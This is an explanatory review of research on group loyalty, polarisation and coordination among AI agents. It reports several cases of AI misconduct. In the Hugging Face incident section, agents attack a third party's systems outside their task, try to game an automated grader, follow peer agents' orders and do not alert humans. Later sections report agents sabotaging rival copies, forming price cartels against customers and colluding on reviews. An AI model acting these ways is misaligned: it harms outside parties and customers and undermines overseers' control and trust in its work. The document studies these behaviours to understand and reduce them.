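Reasoning helps most when an agent can use it to check the answer. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents also reasoned before they acted, sometimes at great length, but they still formed factions. Their game had no correct leader, so reasoning could not identify one. Even on the telescope question, which had a right answer, long reasoning did not stop the Qwen agent from copying its colleagues.

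### Agents with similar personas

Developers often give agents a persona, such as a job and a personality, which creates another kind of group. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trust colleagues whose personas resemble their own. They started with descriptions of imaginary Americans and had a language model write six variations on each, from almost the same person to someone completely unrelated. The three most similar variations counted as the in-group and the other three as the out-group.

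In each trial, an agent playing the original persona saw a question and the answers and descriptions of two peers, one from each group. For example, a 35-year-old software engineer might see answers from a 34-year-old data scientist and a 28-year-old artist. The agent then had to answer without reasoning. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven sets of questions.

In the first test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. When the peers were almost equally similar to the agent, GPT-4o chose the in-group peer's answer 4.3 percentage points more often than the other peer's on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. When one peer was nearly identical to the agent and the other unrelated, the difference was 20.8 points for GPT-4o, 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 35.5 for Qwen3-8B.

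The researchers then made one of the peers right. These are the agents' scores on the same exam when the peers differed most:

| Who gave the right answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither peer | 52.8% | 61.5% | 28.1% |
| Only the unrelated peer | 58.0% | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| Only the similar peer | 87.0% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

A right answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's score by 34 points compared with receiving two wrong answers. A right answer from the unrelated peer raised GPT-4o's score by 5 points and did not help DeepSeek-V3.

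This is strong favouritism, but the scores do not show that it makes agents less accurate overall. If each peer is right equally often, GPT-4o's average score in the last two rows is 72.5 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent when its two peers were almost equally similar to it. The agent gained about as much by trusting the similar peer as it lost by ignoring the unrelated one. Favouritism lowers accuracy when similar peers are less reliable than others, or when they cannot correct the agent because they make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

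A persona also carries more information than a colour. An engineer has some reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question. An agent playing an artist has no such reason to prefer another artist, so comparing agents with expert and non-expert personas would help to distinguish loyalty from sensible trust. Agents may also have been acting as they thought their characters would. The persona descriptions were clearly responsible for the bias in some way, because it almost disappeared when agents could not see their peers' personas.

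When an agent heard from only one peer, who was always wrong, similarity made less difference. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o gave the peer's wrong answer 38.3 per cent of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8 per cent when it was not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5 and 72.6 per cent, so that model's tendency to follow any peer was a much bigger problem than its bias towards similar ones. Lei and colleagues describe these rates as departures from the truth, but GPT-4o's errors rose by 20.1 points with a similar peer, so some of the agents must have been wrong before they heard from the peer.

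GPT-4o showed more favouritism in subjects it knew less well. Across 57 exam subjects, the correlation between its unaided accuracy and its bias was −0.70. An agent that is sure of an answer has little reason to follow either peer, so there is less room for bias. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that conformity in general was also highest on the tasks that models found hardest. Labels and personas are therefore likely to matter more when a team works on problems that one agent can't solve alone than when it answers easy questions.

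## When does a population of agents split into rival camps?

An agent that trusts insiders slightly more than outsiders may do little harm in one conversation. But the bias can grow over many conversations, because agents learn most from those they trust and come to trust those who agree with them. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated such populations in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* to find out when a small bias divides them.

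### How agreement turns into trust

Each agent in the simulation has an opinion on a set of yes-or-no questions and an estimate of how reliable every other agent is. At each step, one agent (the speaker) tells another (the listener) its answer to a question. The listener then revises its own opinion and its estimate of the speaker's reliability.

The revision depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the speaker's answer is right, judging by the listener's own opinion. Let *q* be the chance that the speaker is unreliable, which here means that it reports the opposite of the truth. The listener's probability of hearing that answer is then

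*Z* = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

The first term covers a right answer from a reliable speaker, and the second a wrong answer from an unreliable one. The listener adjusts its opinion and its trust in the directions that make what it heard less surprising, which has two consequences:

- If *p* is above one half, *q* falls, so agreement builds trust. If *p* is below one half, *q* rises.
- If *q* is below one half, the listener moves towards the speaker's answer. If *q* is above one half, it moves away, so a "yes" from an agent it distrusts makes it lean towards "no".

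Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent a label, A or B, unrelated to the questions. A biased listener misjudges how far it agrees with a speaker, depending on the speaker's label. The simulation expresses *p* as a score *h* on the normal curve, where 0 means 50 per cent, 1 means 84 per cent and −1 means 16 per cent. A biased listener uses *h* + *b* for an insider and *h* − *b* for an outsider.

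Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that the listener mildly disagrees with a statement, with a score of −0.2. It has no view yet on whether the speaker is reliable. With the simulation's starting level of uncertainty, one exchange has these effects:

| | Score used | Chance that the statement is right | Chance that the speaker is unreliable, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | −0.2 | 42% | 50% | 53% |
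| Speaker is an insider | 0.3 | 62% | 50% | 46% |
| Speaker is an outsider | −0.7 | 24% | 50% | 58% |

The same statement has made the listener trust the insider more and the outsider less. The listener's opinion hasn't changed yet, because its trust in both speakers was neutral at first. But if both speakers repeat the statement, the listener will move slightly towards the insider's view and slightly away from the outsider's. The listener and the outsider will then disagree more often, which lowers trust further even without the bias.

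### Four collective states

In the main simulations, 100 agents discussed five questions, and each agent heard every other about 500 times. Caticha and colleagues varied the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. They then measured whether agents trusted those who shared their opinions, whether they trusted those who shared their label, and whether opinions matched labels. The populations settled into four states:

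| Bias | Trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents favour the other group (*b* below 0) | Agents distrust their own group and trust the other | No consistent camps |
| Little bias, or few biased agents | Two hostile camps, unrelated to the labels | Opposed between camps, unrelated to the labels |
| Most agents favour their own group | Two hostile camps that match the labels | Opposed between labels |
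| Some agents strongly favour their own group and the rest ignore labels | Follows the labels | Almost unrelated to the labels |

In the first state, an agent trusts members of the other group, but those members distrust one another, so the population cannot split into two camps.

The second state is the most important for interpreting experiments because it can arise without group bias. In eight runs with 400 agents and no bias, opinions were unrelated and trust was random at the start. By the end, the agents had formed two camps, with almost complete trust within each and almost complete distrust between them. Two agents that happen to agree at first come to trust each other, learn from each other and agree more, so which camp an agent joins is a matter of chance. A split is therefore evidence of group loyalty only if the camps match the group labels.

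The third and fourth states differ in how many agents ignore the labels. When every agent had a bias of 0.5, the match between opinions and labels reached 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. When half the agents had a bias of 1 and the other half had none, the match was 0.03, because the unbiased agents formed camps that cut across the labels. It was still 0.03 after a million exchanges per pair instead of 500.

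The number of questions also affects whether opinions follow the labels. When 40 agents discussed 100 questions instead of five, the same four states appeared, but opinions followed the labels under most combinations that favoured insiders. With only five questions, many possible differences between two agents' opinions never come up, so learning cannot change them.

A different bias can prevent the split. When enough agents overestimated how much they agreed with everyone, regardless of label, the population reached a consensus. If enough of them underestimated their agreement instead, distrust spread throughout the population.

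A developer who tests agents one at a time could measure *b*, but could not predict from it which state a population would reach. The same agent could end up in a label-based camp if the other agents share its bias, or in a camp unrelated to labels if few of them do.

### Do language models learn this way?

The agents in these simulations are simple formulas, so Caticha and colleagues ran two tests on GPT-5.6 Luna to see whether a language model revises its opinions and trust in a similar way.

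The first concerned opinions. The model read six records from an invented archive, such as canal entries suggesting which of two locks had opened earlier. The researchers also told it how many of the last 20 such questions a colleague had answered correctly, from none to all. They then added contrary records until the model changed its answer, once with the colleague silent and once after the colleague had stated a conclusion. The difference in the number of records needed shows how much weight the model gave the colleague's statement. Over 550 measurements, the model's opinion moved in the predicted direction 94.7 per cent of the time, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.90.

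The second test measured trust. The model held a firm or tentative opinion on a subject such as whether education needs to be difficult. It read another agent's earlier statements and estimated the chance that the agent's judgement was sound, then estimated again after reading a new statement that agreed or disagreed with the model's view. Across 712 measurements, trust moved in the predicted direction 86.0 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.85.

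These are good results for a formula with one adjustable scale per test, but they don't establish that camps would form. Camps form only if disagreement leads to distrust and that distrust then reverses learning. In the first test, the model distrusted colleagues because of their record of wrong answers. If somebody has been wrong on all of the last 20 two-way questions, believing the opposite of what they say is sensible. In the second test, the model distrusted agents because they disagreed with it, but the researchers did not check whether it then learned in reverse from them. Neither test used group labels, so we also have no estimate of *b* for a language model from them.

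Other evidence suggests that reversed learning is uncommon. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) gave agents on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. Every model either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or stayed where it was. When two communities began with opposing views, the gap between them shrank to between 38 and 55 per cent of its original size. The gap failed to shrink only when Yang induced confirmation bias in the agents, and then it widened only slightly.

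However, agents that don't move further apart may still disagree. When groups of six agents debated in ordinary prose, the groups running on Claude and GPT models converged, but those running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models kept widely different opinions. Such a population can stay divided without any agent learning to oppose the other side.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) found polarisation in some of about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. The agents ran on four small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They had no group labels, but each agent received messages in two inboxes, one for friendly connections and one for unfriendly ones. Communities usually began with weak opinions and became more convinced as they talked. Some then split into opposing camps and others reached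 a consensus. In a formula fitted to the results, friendly connections had more influence than unfriendly ones, which favours consensus.

Caticha and colleagues leave the search for their four states among language-model agents to future work. Lee's agents had labels and a bias, but they almost never did anything that lowered trust. Their trust in outsiders grew more slowly than their trust in insiders, but it did not turn into distrust, so they would have had no reason to learn in reverse.

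### Too many requests for too few places

Agents can also fail to share a resource when they have no labels or opinions. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested this on groups of three or four agents. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. The resource could supply only one or two units, and more requests than that overloaded it. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point.

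The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. All six date from 2025 or earlier. With four agents and two units, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, the four would have overloaded the resource in 31 per cent of rounds, because 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes contain three or four requests.

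Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike, see the same pattern in recent rounds and all make requests at once. This would cause more overloads even if no agent asked too often. Four agents that each request half the time overload the resource in 31 per cent of rounds if they act independently, and in 50 per cent if they always act together. But acting together cannot account for all of the larger models' failures. Agents that request half the time can overload the resource in at most two thirds of rounds, with exactly three asking in those rounds and none in the rest. The larger models' failure rate was 72.5 per cent, so they must also have asked too often.

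The comparison between large and small models is also weak. Mori and Johnson point out that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the personalities in the agents' instructions. Those personalities made a much larger difference than the 19-point gap between model sizes. In groups of three large-model agents with one unit to share, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent.

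### Are these tribes?

Mori and Johnson report that three "tribes" emerged among the 154 agents. They identified the tribes by measuring five aspects of each agent's behaviour, such as how often it made requests, and using a standard program to sort the agents into three clusters.

| "Tribe" | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent made a request | Rounds in which its request added to an overload |
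|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% |

These "tribes" are clusters of similar behaviour rather than loyal groups. An agent cannot favour members of a group if it doesn't know that the group exists or who is in it. The agents could not communicate or identify one another, and nobody told them that the other players were language models. The program pooled agents from all 43 runs, so most members of a "tribe" never played in the same game.

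The agents' instructions explain much of how they sorted into clusters. Agents told to be cautious fell into the Conservative cluster 58 per cent of the time, and those told to be optimistic fell into the Opportunistic cluster 73 per cent of the time.

The clusters are also hard to reconcile with the overload rates. With four agents and two units, an overload takes at least three requests, so a 72.5 per cent overload rate means the average agent added to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models belong to the Aggressive cluster, whose average is 21 per cent. That average would have to be higher even if the cluster's other members had never added to an overload. The two results may come from different sets of runs.

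The tribes in the follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), are real groups, but Johnson programmed them. The seven agents ran on tiny models, versions of GPT-2 (released in 2019), Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number, without reasoning about the game. Separate code turned the prediction into a chance of making a request and gave each agent a disposition to follow its model's prediction or do the opposite.

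In the most elaborate version, the code gave each agent a loyalty score that depended on how well its tribe was doing. An agent whose score fell too low moved to the tribe with the most similar disposition. The agents usually ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one left over. Johnson says it remains an open question whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

In populations of 15, these tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six agents, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. Johnson attributes this to tribes limiting how many agents move together. Seven agents acting together can make seven requests at once, while a tribe of three makes only three. When there is plenty of room, the same division keeps demand more uneven than it needs to be.

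Johnson also found that more sophisticated populations did worse when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, and better when it could serve more. "Sophisticated" here means that the population has a mixture of models that adjust their dispositions by trial and error, not that the models are larger or cleverer. In the simplest population, which did best under scarcity, each agent tossed a biased coin. Johnson set the bias so that average demand matched the resource's capacity, which the other agents did not know. The result is a good argument for giving devices a calibrated random rule when a resource is scarce, but it provides little evidence about the effects of intelligence.

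It also doesn't show that tribe members profit at others' expense. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's prediction won 84 per cent of rounds, and the resource overloaded in 92 per cent. But holding back during an overload counts as a win, and these agents won mostly that way. An agent that never made a request would have won even more often.

### Agents that feel threatened

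In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a direct reason to see another group as an enemy, which neither resource study did. They placed 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them at random into Group A and Group B. The agents had jobs and personalities, and decided for themselves where to go, whom to talk to and what to do.

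Throughout each run, the researchers inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents read that they strongly felt the other group threatened their safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat. Others read that they felt it threatened their values and traditions, a symbolic threat. A third set read both, and a fourth read that they felt neither. Another language model then identified the hostile acts in the record.

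Realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat did (regression coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16), and adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Symbolic threat led to hostility almost entirely by making agents more biased towards their own group, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. In-group bias predicted later hostile acts, but hateful language did not.

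Hostility peaked early and then declined, although the statements continued. Agents that had non-hostile contact with the other group in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next. The researchers did not assign this contact, so the difference may partly reflect which agents were already less hostile. In further runs with groups of 20 and 5, the larger group committed most of the hostile acts, especially when the two groups lived in separate parts of town.

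The experiment shows that a belief about a threat can turn arbitrary groups against each other. It is weaker evidence that a real threat would do so, because nothing in the town was scarce or under attack. Telling an agent "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" is close to telling it how to act. Agents in the comparison condition were told that they did not feel threatened, so that condition was not neutral either.

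The choice of model also matters. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, because it had relatively few restrictions on hostile behaviour. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility completely or refused to produce it. A developer using those models could have run the same town with the same threats and seen no conflict.

### Why the evidence on scarcity and threat disagrees

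In other experiments, hardship did not reliably turn groups against each other. Lee's limit on friendly actions did not increase favouritism. When Chen had one group exclude, blame and rob the other, favouritism rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the jobs available to its agents from 12 to 6 per round. Collisions between agents increased, but some agents took on more hard jobs and completed them more successfully.

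These studies changed different conditions. Lee gave each agent its own allowance, so an insider's gain was not an outsider's loss. *The Energy Society* reduced a common supply, but collisions over jobs do not show whether agents favour a group. Chen's agents suffered losses caused by the other group, while Abdurahman and colleagues' agents only believed they were in danger.

The agents also differed in how they could respond. In the virtual town, an agent could insult, intimidate or disrupt others. Chen's agents could divide points, keep them or, in one version, pay to change teams, but they could not attack anyone. An agent that has just lost points to the other group may keep more for itself. It then has less to give to insiders, so its favouritism can look smaller even if it resents the outsiders.

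Realistic conflict theory is about groups with real conflicts of interest, and none of these experiments tests it cleanly. A better test would vary the size of a supply that two labelled groups share, and hide the labels in half the runs. If scarcity made agents more selfish in general, they would take more from everyone whether or not the labels were visible, whereas if it made them more loyal, they would take more from outsiders only when the labels were visible.

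## Have AI agents shown group loyalty in realistic work?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately teamed up to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They called one another "peers" and the group "the collective", and some risked or ended their own work so that others could learn from it. This case is much closer to real work than dividing points between groups called Blue and Gold, but the agents also had reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to loyalty.

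### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

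OpenAI expected each agent to complete its task alone, but some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them noticed signs of other agents and left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages on the same improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The first agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A newcomer with the same task and a larger budget chose a similar name, and PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to this "exact duplicate". Some agents with identical tasks formed teams. But most of the work on the board was for everyone's benefit, because the agents all wanted an automated grader to pass them on tasks they could not complete.

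The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work because the agents hoped to find information about the grader there. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. They generally knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions several that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

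### Ending a run for the others

Some of the agents' tests of how the grader worked required an agent to risk failing its own task or to submit its work early. Submitting ended the agent's run, so it could not use what the others learned. Coordinators therefore looked for volunteers, mostly among agents with little budget left.

One agent still had a very large budget but hesitated to submit, because submitting would help the team but forfeit its own chance. It then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run a test and then tried to delay it. A recruiter said the agent had nothing to lose and the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent seems to have run the test, citing "continuity and fairness". It may have been keeping its promise, or it may have given in to pressure, as did the students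 who competed harder when they expected to answer to their own side.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty than they appear, because many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer obtained by cheating. In the twelve-agent example, an agent that gives up 1 point so that another gains 3 must value each of the other's points at more than one third of its own. If it expects to lose only 0.03 points, just over one hundredth is enough. In contrast, an agent that still had a good chance of passing proposed one series of tests but called off its own test minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

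The agents' everyday work provides better evidence of concern for others. Agents shared discoveries that no longer helped their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where an agent works only on its own task while urging others to solve the general problems. They often took on a share of the common work without considering whether it would benefit them, though they preferred work that would also help with their own task.

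The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that this may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

### Four explanations

The agents may have cooperated because they identified with the group, because they all wanted to pass, because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents, or because they copied what others were doing. These explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts that a different change would reduce cooperation:

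| Reason for cooperating | Agents should cooperate less if |
|---|---|
| Group identity | the others carry a different group label |
| Shared interest in passing | they can pass without help |
| Training to work with other agents | they have not had that training |
| Copying | they see others refusing |

The incident provides little direct evidence of group identity, because the agents rarely had to choose between an insider and an outsider who needed the same help. Agents running on two different models worked together, so they did not treat the model family as a strict boundary. They gave Hugging Face's interests little weight, as parochial loyalty would predict, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have done the same.

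A shared interest in passing explains more. At the investigators' request, AI agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.)

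The tasks that agents discussed also suggest that they came together out of need. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. However, the agents were partly mistaken about the problem they shared. They believed the grader would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version checked only whether it was correct, and many of them already had an answer that would have passed.

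### Trained to take orders?

OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that some of its models learn to start subagents, which do part of a task and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes that its models carried this habit over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate, and the training process rewarded them for it.

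This would explain why agents followed instructions from strangers. A quarter of the 100 agents joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the work. One agent stopped because it thought it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Deference also restrained one agent, which asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as unethical.

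In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that it is now important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. He points out that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. If Anthropic uses similar subagent training, that would suggest the training is responsible for the coordination. A more direct test would be to train two models identically, except that only one trains with subagents, and then give both the same impossible tasks and message board.

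*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this by recreating parts of the incident with publicly available models and simulated peers. The models rarely asked other agents for help, but they did so much more often when the researchers added a line saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Because that line also works as an instruction, the result shows that agents seek help when they think they should. It doesn't show that training had the same effect on OpenAI's model.

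Models also differed in how often they reasoned about other agents. In another part of the reproduction, GLM 5.2 did so in only 2 per cent of runs, even when there were obvious signs of its peers. The newer GLM 5.3 did so in 92 per cent and often shared what it had found. A test on one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next version from the same developer.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began to coordinate when a single line in their configuration listed a shared message board. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none of them shared a key. This result is consistent with the idea that agents look for each other when they are stuck, but it does not show whether the key holders would have helped if they had read the requests.

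### Following peers, or thinking alike

Copying could explain how an attack by a few agents grew to include hundreds. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and participation then rose rapidly to more than 90 per cent. This resembles Chen's experiments, where agents followed the pattern they had seen in their group.

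Anderson cautions that the strength of this influence is not yet clear, and that these agents may have been more open to it than others. They generally had to be looking for ways to cheat already to find the board, so their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they wanted to do. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

Agents on the same model may also make the same choice without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. An experimenter could separate copying from thinking alike by showing some agents a board full of peers joining an attack, others a board full of peers refusing, and a third group the same information without any peers.

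In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested both processes in a simpler setting. Up to 128 copies of a model took the same quiz. The researchers made up the four answers so that no copy could already know them, and gave each copy only two. The copies could exchange answers on a shared wiki, but they could open a page only by typing its exact title. Their instructions forbade sharing answers and never mentioned that the other players were copies.

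The researchers measured how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Across five models, the average rate rose from 17 per cent with two copies to 56 per cent with 128. The copies could find each other's pages because they tended to think of the same titles, and a larger population was more likely to include a copy that had posted the answer under the title a reader tried.

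In the largest populations, copying added to this cooperation. Instances of Gemma 3 27B posted their own answers more often after reading a page with more notes on it, and a further experiment confirmed that the page was the cause. Agents may therefore cooperate against their instructions both because they think alike and because they see others doing it, even when nobody has told them they belong to a group.

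The same experiment also produced a pattern that looks like homophily and, on its own, might be mistaken for loyalty. When the researchers mixed Gemma 3 27B with Qwen3-8B, each model's copies mostly exchanged answers among themselves, because the two models preferred different titles. The pages did not show who had written them, so the agents could not have been favouring their own family.

### Copies that sabotage one another

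Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger. Conflict and miscoordination, the other two types of failure that Hammond and colleagues describe, can result from different kinds of training. Agents that train as subagents may learn to follow a group too readily. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may take credit for others' work or hide their own methods. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit or threaten rivals.

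According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to threaten rivals in a business simulation but also formed illegal cartels with them. Making agents less trusting therefore does not reliably prevent collusion.

Anthropic produced conflict between copies of the same model by giving them incompatible tasks. Three instances had to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Researchers observed each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

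Instances of every model soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by locking the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Anthropic attributes this to the older models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In the more successful runs, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised, removed what they had used for sabotage and asked a human to decide.

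The 98 per cent figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 first won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 instances held a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the losers accepted the winner's language even though their own instructions required another. The agent working in Rust, a programming language known for its speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

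The agents came into conflict even though they ran on the same model, but the experiment is a limited test of loyalty between copies. One instance of Mythos Preview worried its actions might harm "real colleagues", so it may not have realised that its opponents were copies of itself. Anthropic also did not compare these runs with runs using three agents from different model families. If agents are loyal to their own model, they should fight less when they know their opponents are copies than when they believe their opponents are other models.

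The experiment shows that agents can come into conflict without groups. Each instance acted alone against the other two, and its instructions gave it a reason to obstruct them. Sabotage between two teams of agents therefore does not by itself show out-group hostility, because the teams may have incompatible tasks. To test for hostility, an experimenter would need to give the teams compatible tasks, or change their labels while keeping the tasks the same.

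### A cartel without loyalty

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents cooperated very well with each other at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Customers in this type of game prefer the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even when Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices exactly by watching the public listings.

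An example shows why selfish sellers might collude. Suppose three sellers buy items at a wholesale price of 10, charge 16, and share 60 customers equally, with each customer buying one item. Each seller makes 20 × 6 = 120 per round, and the customers together pay 360 more than they would at the wholesale price. A seller that slightly undercuts the others can win all 60 customers and make almost 360, but only once if the others respond by dropping their price to 10. Colluding for three rounds would have earned it slightly more. With eight sellers, each makes only 45 per round, so colluding takes eight rounds to earn more than undercutting once.

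The sellers cooperated at outsiders' expense, as a loyal group might, but profit-seeking is enough to explain this. Loyalty would be a better explanation if sellers kept their prices high in a round they knew was the last, when undercutting could no longer lead to retaliation. Loyal sellers might also collude with sellers that shared their label and undercut those that did not.

Thinking alike doesn't always help copies cooperate, either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

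Another test of loyalty is whether colluding agents protect each other when questioned. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this with GPT-6 Luna agents that had to accept or reject a partner's work. Agents with a history of colluding accepted the work in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history. The colluding agents accepted it without receiving the log they needed to check it, but they admitted this when an auditor asked, and no agent covered for its partner. This exploratory test used only one model, but it suggests that agents can keep colluding without being willing to lie for each other.

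## What reduces group favouritism among AI agents?

An agent can favour its group only if it can tell who belongs to it. Lee's agents showed no trust gap when they could not see group labels, and Chen's agents mostly stopped favouring insiders once new handles made those insiders unrecognisable. Hiding group labels is therefore the simplest remedy, but it also hides information that agents and auditors may need.

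### Hiding group labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend keeping model names out of everything agents read, including their instructions and message headers. An orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks and passes on messages, would keep the names. It could still send work to the most suitable model, and an auditor could still trace a fault to a particular developer. Agents would see only what matters for the task, such as which other agents can run code.

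Hiding team labels should also save money. In the two voting games, teams with visible labels used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success as teams without them, because they wrote more and succeeded less often.

Hiding group labels fails if something else reveals the group. Writing style revealed little in these games, but some models can recognise their own writing, and newer ones may be better at it. A job description can also act as a label, since agents in *Truth or Tribe* trusted colleagues whose personas resembled their own. Showing a colleague's success rate on similar tasks would be safer than showing its job title. It would also preserve any useful information that a model family's name carries, for example if one family's models are better at chemistry.

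### Hiding who wrote an answer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested a related kind of anonymity. In a debate between agents, each agent answers a question, reads other agents' answers and revises its own. The prompt normally tells an agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi and colleagues removed this information and put the answers in random order.

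In their main experiments, five copies of one model debated and each copy read one peer's answer. The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched to the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept its own 19 per cent of the time. Without the attributions, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent. Attributions made agents defer to their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. (The judges described earlier had the opposite bias, giving higher scores to work labelled as their own.)

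The researchers explain this with a simple model of belief. An agent starts with some confidence in each answer, *a*, and adds a weight *w* to an answer when it reads it. The weight can depend on who wrote the answer. The chance of switching to the peer's answer is then

(*a*(peer's answer) + *w*(peer)) / (total confidence after reading).

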